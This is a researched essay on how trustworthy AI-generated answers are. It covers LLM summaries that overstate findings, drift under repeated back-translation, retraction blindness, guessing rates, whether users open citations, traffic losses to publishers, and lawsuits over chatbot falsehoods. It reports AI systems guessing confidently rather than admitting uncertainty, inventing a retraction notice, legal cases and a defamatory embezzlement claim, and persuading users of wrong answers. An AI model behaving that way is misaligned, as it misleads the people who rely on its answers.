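A summary has to leave something out, and what goes is often a limit on the claim. Here is an invented example, starting from a careful sentence about the LEAP trial:

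| What has gone | What is left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | In infants with severe eczema or egg allergy but no skin reaction to peanut, eating peanut early may cut the rate of peanut allergy at five from 13.7% to 1.9%. |
| The population | In infants, eating peanut early may cut the rate of peanut allergy at five from 13.7% to 1.9%. |
| The effect size | In infants, eating peanut early may reduce peanut allergy. |
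| The "may" | Eating peanut early reduces peanut allergy in infants. |

The second version is already wrong, because most infants' risk is far below 13.7%. The last version is a fair slogan for the general public, but it leaves out that a baby with severe eczema may need an allergy test first.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models broaden findings. They had ten models summarize 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full reports of clinical studies, and collected 4,900 summaries. Coders called a conclusion "generalised" if it described a whole category of people or things instead of a specific or counted group, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third coder checked 100 texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the others.

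Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. Many more of the newer models' summaries did, and for most models an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse:

| | Plain request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

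Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the warning worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable answers, so models learn to produce them. They tested neither idea. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, did help. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at a more typical setting.

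One of the original conclusions was that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added the word "safe". In a summary of an experiment on climate disinformation, ChatGPT-4 left out every effect size and changed "participants" to "individuals".

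For the full reports, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. These are odds, not proportions, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' would have. The experts' summaries were not clearly broader than the original articles. But most readers never see *Journal Watch*, and a comparison with university press releases might have made the models look better.

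Even changing "reduced" to "reduces" counted as generalising in the coding, though few readers would be misled by the tense alone. A summary could drop an effect size or a "may" without counting as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee mention that the broader claims often still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so missing hedges were probably not the main fault.

These models are now old, so the results do not give an error rate for the chatbots people use today. Newer models generally did worse than older ones in the test, but Claude's summaries stayed close to the originals throughout, so the decline was not universal. Two studies from 2026 address related problems but do not repeat the test on current models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret general scientific claims, and warns that chatbots may summarise findings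 more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

The other study, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), suggests that a faithful summary can also overstate a result. It reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and a few journals from one publisher. Abstracts are often free when the full article is not, so a system with retrieval may see only the more confident version, in which the authors had already dropped the qualification.

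### Passing a text through a model many times

If a model's summary becomes a web page and another model summarises that page, small changes can build up. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The study used 150 texts from each of three sources, which were news articles, books and film scripts. After each round, a judge model split the new version into separate facts and checked them against the original.

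One news item began with a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the other language was Thai.

- After two rounds, the load was a single slab, and it had caused damage to a car worth "up to" £50,000.
- After ten, a bus received a $50,000 fine because a rock had come off it.
- After 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there was an explosion.
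- After 100, a small car received the compensation.

Every version is fluent and includes the figure of 50,000, but the figure stops being the value of the car. A reader who saw only the last version would have no reason to suspect an error, except perhaps its odd statement that a car received compensation.

The damage depended heavily on the language and the model. With Llama, facts in the news texts disappeared more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. With a second model, Mistral 7B, the ratio was more than five to one. When the two models shared the work in Thai, they did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature slowed the losses but did not stop them.

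Psychologists have been running similar experiments on people for much longer. In Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), each person read a story, wrote it down from memory and passed the new version on. The stories became shorter, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), had people pass along a description of a picture by word of mouth. About 70% of the details were gone after five or six retellings. By Hooper's rule, that means each person passed on roughly 80% of the details they heard.

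These results don't show that models are better at retelling than people, because Bartlett's and Allport's subjects worked from memory, while the models had the previous version in front of them. Writers who cite a paper can also look at it, and about 17% of medical citations still contain an error, but that comparison is imperfect too because the writers don't have to translate the paper into Thai first. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield made a closer comparison in 2023, when they gave an early ChatGPT model stories from earlier experiments on people. Like the people, the model tended to keep stereotypes, threats and bad news. If newer models share this tendency, a frightening side effect may survive more retellings than the fact that it is rare.

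Mohamed and colleagues used small models that were well behind the best even in 2025, and hardly any real text goes through 100 translations. An AI answer that draws directly on a guideline adds only one retelling. The experiment is more relevant when AI-written pages become sources for other AI-written pages, because nobody in that chain has to go back to the guideline. Even then, the two-round version of the lorry story is a more realistic guide than the exploding bus. It contains the sort of slip that someone would catch only by checking the original.

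### Whether models know about retractions

A model trained on a paper may also have been trained on news reports of its retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models connect such papers with their retractions. He chose 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three models, without web access, the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether it had been retracted.

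OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers and recognised the same 14. By chance, all three would have recognised about one paper in common at most, so asking a second model would seldom have helped.

Even a correct "yes" often came with a wrong explanation. Gemma correctly identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and results that nobody could reproduce. According to the journal's notice, the reasons were instead that the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the researchers had made and processed their measurements.

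The test may slightly understate what the models could recall about retractions, because Thelwall's instructions told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many of the wrong answers included a statement that the text showed no sign of a retraction. But a direct question about retraction is also an easy test, since someone who asks what a paper found will not usually ask whether it has been retracted. Earlier work by Thelwall and colleagues suggested that models might never mention a retraction unprompted. Human authors do badly too, acknowledging the retraction in only about 5% of the passages that cite retracted biomedical papers.

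The models rarely made false claims of retraction. Thelwall also gave them the full text of 34,070 articles in good standing, and got 55 such claims in about 49,000 usable answers. One included a complete but invented retraction notice, with accusations of plagiarism and mathematical errors.

Thelwall did not test models with web access, but an accidental result suggests how retrieval might help. Three papers in the collection of supposedly sound articles turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full texts, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. Retrieval would probably help a great deal when the system fetches the journal's current page, but much less when it fetches an old copy from an author's website or a news story from before the retraction. The system would also have to mention the retraction to a reader who had asked about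 something else.

### Guessing when the model does not know

A careful expert sometimes says "I don't know", which spares the listener a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do the same. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including areas of health and law. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Each has one short, exact answer. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if confident.

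Another model then grades the answers. To a question about the energy content of coal coke, for example, the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and admitting uncertainty counts as not answering. If i answers are wrong, p are partly correct and a are missing, the guessing rate (which the company calls the hallucination rate) is

i / (p + i + a)

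A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

Leading models differed enormously in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Even that was not the top of the range. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one can work out that Claude Fable 5.1 guessed about 69% of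 the time:

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave 11 times as many wrong answers as Argon. Both have a net score of 46 because each wrong answer cancels a right one. That may be reasonable for a pub quiz, but a wrong answer about a drug dose is usually much worse than none. Argon would be the better choice for such questions, even though it leaves half the questions without a full answer.

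The test also shows that a model can know more without guessing less. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that the most accurate models answered only 39% of the questions correctly. A year later, Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly on a version from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Yet its guessing rate is higher than the 64% of Grok 4, one of the two most accurate models in 2025.

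Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The gap between 2% and Artificial Analysis's 50% probably comes mostly from differences in the questions and the way of counting, so neither figure refutes the other.

How often people get wrong answers in ordinary use also depends on how often they ask something the model can't answer. If that were 5% of questions, a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer would give about 15 wrong answers per 500 questions asked, and one that guesses on 4% would give one. Retrieval should reduce the number of questions a system can't answer. But the testers told the models to answer only if confident, which few people do, and without that instruction the models may guess more. The guessing rate hardly matters for a question like when to start peanut,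 which many web pages discuss. It matters more to a parent whose baby has a rare disorder, and that parent is also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

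## Experiments and traffic data on whether readers open the sources

A link protects only the readers who follow it, and most measurements suggest that few do.

### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised field experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop. For two weeks in January and February 2026, a browser extension recorded what they clicked. For 374 randomly chosen participants, it also removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

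People in the first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of these triggered an overview, or would have without the extension.

| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% and made searches without a click 33% more common. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Overviews did not measurably change how often people searched or clicked on adverts. Across all searches, with or without an overview, they reduced clicks by about 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen revised the 38% figure to 39.8% and the 33% figure to 34.5%.

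The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. People clicked just as often when the overview was lower on the page as when there was none, though Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of questions. Clicks on the first ordinary result fell the most, from 0.23 per search to 0.12 when an overview sat above it. Since the top few results tend to be slightly more reliable than the pages overviews cite, some of the lost visits would probably have gone to more reliable sources.

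Fewer than 5% of people in either group were sure they had noticed a change in Google during the study. Those without overviews were just as satisfied and found information just as easily. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference in how long people stayed on a page or how often they left immediately, which does not support Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors. These results suggest that overviews reduced visits to websites without helping searchers much, although the survey did not test whether people had found the right answer.

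In AI Mode, people made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many people in that group removed the extension or bypassed it, so those who remained may have liked AI more than most people do.

Fewer clicks don't always mean less checking, because without an overview people usually click a result to get the answer, and many stop after one page. But they do see the claim as its author presented it, with any qualifications and the author's name. Someone who has read an overview already has an answer and must make an extra effort to see these details.

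### How often people open a cited source

Pew Research Center has the best records of how often people click the sources cited in AI overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People opened a source cited in an overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

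The comparison between pages is weaker evidence than the experiment because the searches for which Google shows overviews differ from those for which it doesn't, though the differences in the results remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of queries. The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers collected the results pages ten days to six weeks after people visited them, when some overviews may have cited different sources, and recorded at most three sources for each overview.

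Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If they counted only clicks from pages with an overview, people opened a cited source about three times in every 100 such searches. That rate is lower than that of the occasional reader in the checking formula, who looked up one claim in 20. It also overstates how much people check, because Xu and colleagues counted about 13 claims in the average overview, and one click is rarely enough to check them all.

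People don't open many more sources when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to rate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where they clicked on a reference about 12% of the time and hovered over one about 22% of the time. They were still highly satisfied with most of the answers. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the students mostly judged accuracy without using the sources.

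Readers of a newspaper's website behaved differently. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the *Washington Post*'s site in October and November 2024. A random group of 10,922 saw an AI answer, with links to up to five *Post* articles, above the usual results. These readers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. Clicks on the usual results fell by 21 percentage points, so the links replaced only some of the lost clicks.

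The difference from Google may come more from the readers than from the design of the links. Someone searching a newspaper's site has probably come to read articles, while someone asking Google for a temperature or a date may need only a number. The *Post* also offered only its own articles, so readers did not have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar site.

### What a citation does to trust

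Even unopened links can affect what readers believe. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Among those who saw citations, some got links from a web search for the answer, and others got unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

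Citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People could see a link's address by holding the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. If they are right, the readers who check citations were already suspicious, and the citations reassure other readers without being opened.

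A larger experiment, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), showed 4,927 US adults information on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccines for adults. People trusted the same information less when it was presented as an AI answer than as ordinary search results. Adding references to the AI answer raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid or were broken or invented. The random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment were about other subjects, so they may have been easier to recognise as wrong.

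Li and Aral also displayed the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. The percentages were random, but high ones led to more trust than low ones. References had a clear effect for three of the nine subjects, including inflation, but not for vaccines or healthcare. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw an AI answer without them.

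People's trust in an AI answer also seems to depend on the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain for the publishers' body AOP. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the AI answer. The figure was about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% for one they completely distrusted. AOP has an interest in this result because publishers want AI companies to pay for their content. The survey also shows only a correlation, and some people may simply trust both newspapers and chatbots.

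If the effect is real, readers are treating the outlet's name as a sign of credibility. That makes sense only when the system has reported the outlet correctly, which Meta AI failed to do with *Le Point*.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

Readers would not need sources if they could recognise wrong answers on sight. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this, using two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An earlier group of students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly. Participants gave their own answers, then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others.

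When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted. They followed 67% of the advice from an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the advice from one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better (38%). Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

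These models were told to persuade, and ordinary chatbots are not, so the results probably exaggerate how well a chatbot would defend a mistake. But the lack of feedback is realistic. A parent who asks about infant feeding may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, or never find out, and so may lack the track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert.

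Looking at the source should help people avoid an AI's errors, and an experiment with videos shows how inaccurate their answers can be when they don't. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. The assistant greatly improved the accuracy of people who had not watched the relevant part of the video. In the last round, the experimenters secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers, and accuracy among people who had not watched that part fell to about 20%.

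AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost never answered "I don't know". Without a reward for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet felt more confident. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying them for accuracy made them more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

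Giving people the means to check does not solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each and was wrong on half of them. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, it suggested the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited, but many still accepted wrong answers.

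Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. People also agreed more with a friendlier chatbot when it was wrong. The checking formula includes a gain from readers who look up whatever seems odd. That gain may be small in practice, because many people don't choose what to check that way.

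People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. The experimenters had chosen the first chatbot's wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for a second chatbot to make the same mistakes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that chatbots share errors.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia and publishers

The people who write the sources also lose something when readers don't visit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (February 2026) that AI overviews had reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, but they have since revised the estimate to about 5%.

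Both versions use a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers measured how traffic to English articles changed after Google introduced overviews in the United States, then subtracted the change in traffic to the same articles in other languages, whose readers mostly did not have overviews yet. The difference should be the effect of the overviews, if traffic in all the languages would otherwise have followed the same trend.

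The February version used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and compared numbers of views rather than percentages:

| Wikipedia edition | Daily views per article before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |

English articles lost 242 views a day and Hindi articles lost 45, so subtracting the losses of these small editions left most of the English loss. But the Hindi and Indonesian editions lost a larger percentage of their views than the English edition, even though most of their readers had no overviews. The 15% therefore depended heavily on measuring losses in views rather than percentages.

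The revised version compares percentages, uses the German and French editions, and counts only visits directly from search engines. Each comparison covers about 500,000 articles. English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. A shorter comparison with Japanese still shows a 16.5% fall, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give it less weight because the Japanese edition has a very different audience.

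A 5% fall means about 100 million fewer visits a month. This average includes readers outside the United States and searches that triggered no overview, so it is compatible with the much larger effect that Agarwal and Sen found when an overview appeared. Although Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, the links did not make up for the lost visits.

Evidence on commercial publishers is less systematic. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body, in which the typical publisher's traffic from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported falls as gains. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. These two cases don't show how overviews affect a typical site, because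 sites with large losses are more likely to report them and Google also changes its rankings for other reasons.

### Fewer questions in public

Chatbots can also draw people away from sites where experts answer questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts did not change noticeably, so the site was losing good contributions as well as repetitive questions.

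Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in comparable communities on Reddit. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit. Programmers who enjoy each other's company have a reason to stay even when a chatbot can give them working code.

Later visitors to Stack Overflow can read an exchange, vote on it and point out that an answer no longer works, which they can't do with a chatbot's private answer. Chatbots were also trained on such exchanges, so a shortage of new exchanges could eventually make chatbot answers worse.

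### What a visit brings, and whether licences can replace it

Most obviously, visits bring publishers money. At least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cite carry display advertising, according to Xu and colleagues, while Google's own adverts stay on the results page. Visitors may also subscribe or come back, which helps a publisher pay for its next investigation.

Unpaid writers also care about having readers. In 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors elsewhere, who could still edit, then contributed 42.8% less on average. Overviews probably affect editors far less, because losing 5% of search visits is much less drastic than losing most of an audience overnight. Wikipedia also finds new editors among its readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that fewer visits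 could weaken the incentive to maintain the pages that AI answers depend on, but they did not measure this.

Some visitors report errors. A small loss of readers hardly matters for a popular page, where plenty of people are left to notice a mistake, but it can matter a lot for an obscure one, such as the page with the false claim about John Seigenthaler. If each reader has a 4% chance of catching an error, ten readers have a 34% chance of catching it between them, and six have a 22% chance.

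AI companies can reply that they pay for some of what they use. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year to use its content in AI products. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site with advertising would lose about $11–37 million a year if it lost as many visits as English Wikipedia did. One licence can therefore make up for a large loss of advertising income, at least for a newspaper as well known as the *Times*.

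Most sites can't negotiate such a deal. Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers, and note that payments don't bring subscribers or information about what readers want. Licensing also makes a publisher more dependent on the company that pays. Wikipedia, by contrast, lets anyone reuse its text for free under its licence, though it sells large companies a faster and more convenient feed. Licence fees also don't replace readers who notice errors, such as a wrong date, and report them to editors.

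Publishers can also offer AI answers on their own sites. In the *Washington Post* experiment, readers who saw AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall. The newspaper kept its readers because the extra searches took place on its own site. Lee and colleagues caution that when people ask follow-up questions on Google or in ChatGPT, the extra searches may benefit only the company that runs the service.

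## Court rulings on who is responsible for a false AI answer

A doctor who gives dangerous advice can be successfully sued or lose their licence or reputation. None of this can happen to an AI system, so the consequences of a false answer fall on the company behind it, someone who repeated the answer, or the person it harmed. The assurance view holds that a speaker takes responsibility for what the listener comes to believe, and judges now have to decide whether anybody has taken that responsibility for an AI answer. They have found this easiest to decide when a person or firm adopted the answer as its own. They disagree about whether companies that make chatbots and search summaries have taken responsibility, and these companies often argue that users knew the answer might be wrong.

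### Companies and the chatbots on their websites

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy excluded claims made after the trip.

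*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated a chatbot's false answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its agents or representatives told people, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

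The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the two fares after taxes and charges.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called it low-level and thought its analysis superficial. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on and never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so a person may well have written the chatbot's reply in advance.

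A German case from May 2026 has fuller reasoning and clearly involves AI. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, also practise there. The clinic's chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither has that qualification. In reply to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist, and each time it offered to book an appointment. The clinic said the developer had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which did not contain the error.

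The clinic told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the answers. The court replied that the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could control it. After the association complained, an added instruction and a filter on the German word for "specialist" had stopped the false answers. The clinic should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and taken these steps before launch.

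The clinic also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The court knew of no evidence for this. It thought many people trust a computer's answer especially because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. In experiments, few people open the sources, which supports the court's doubt that people check AI answers. The evidence is less clear on whether people trust AI more than other sources.

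The court banned the clinic from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That seems likely where, as in both cases, the chatbot answers questions about the company's own business and the company knows the right answers. Since January 2026, a California statute has also prevented defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

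### Lawyers who file invented cases

The fine Magnus describes, for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, came in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without checking the cases. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the cases and told the court.

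In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Castel did not object to the use of AI as such. Under federal rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made reasonable inquiries, and LoDuca had made none. Castel also faulted the lawyers heavily for standing by the cases after the court questioned them. ChatGPT's maker was not a party, so he did not have to decide whether it was responsible too.

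The punishment did not stop others. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database had passed 500 court decisions involving invented AI material and was growing by several a day. Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer, who have no law licence that could be taken away. The total depends on how often someone notices the invented material, so it doesn't measure what share of filings contain it.

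Courts are better placed than journals to catch invented citations. Almost nobody corrects the ones in published biomedical papers, but in a lawsuit the opposing side gains by looking up every case, and the judge can punish the person who signed the filing.

### A warned reader

Defamation is different because the injured person is usually the subject of the false statement, not the reader. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The lawsuit did not involve Walters.

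Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The first was that the text did not defame Walters. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it to describe actual facts, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), by the legal blogger Eric Goldman, adds that Riehl knew the version he was using had no information from after the lawsuit began. Riehl established within 90 minutes that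 the accusation was false.

The other two grounds were that Walters could not prove fault or recover damages. On fault, OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn argued that the company leads its industry in reducing such errors and works hard to warn users about those that remain. The lawyers say the judge adopted all their arguments.

The first ground depends on an unusually well-informed reader, and would not obviously apply if one of Walters's listeners had believed the accusation. Even then, the ground of fault could protect OpenAI if warnings and better-than-average efforts are enough to rule out negligence. It's doubtful that they should always be enough. Hinchman's speaker, who adds "don't take my word for it", at least names a book to check. A general warning covers every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help a reader find the false ones. The ruling comes from a single state trial court,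 and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Google's search summaries

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a case against Google that avoids some of Walters's problems. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company said in its March 2025 complaint that former customers had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River also said that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

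If the allegations are true, Wolf River differs from Walters because readers believed the statement and a loss followed. But the allegations come from one side, and by November 2025 no court had ruled on whether Google was responsible.

A regional court in Munich ruled in May 2026 on who is responsible for a false AI answer. Typing a publisher's name into Google brought up "Betrugsmasche" (scam) as a suggested search term. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", then described the publisher as known for dubious practices and "subscription traps", linked it to unrelated companies and gave customers advice on what to do. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

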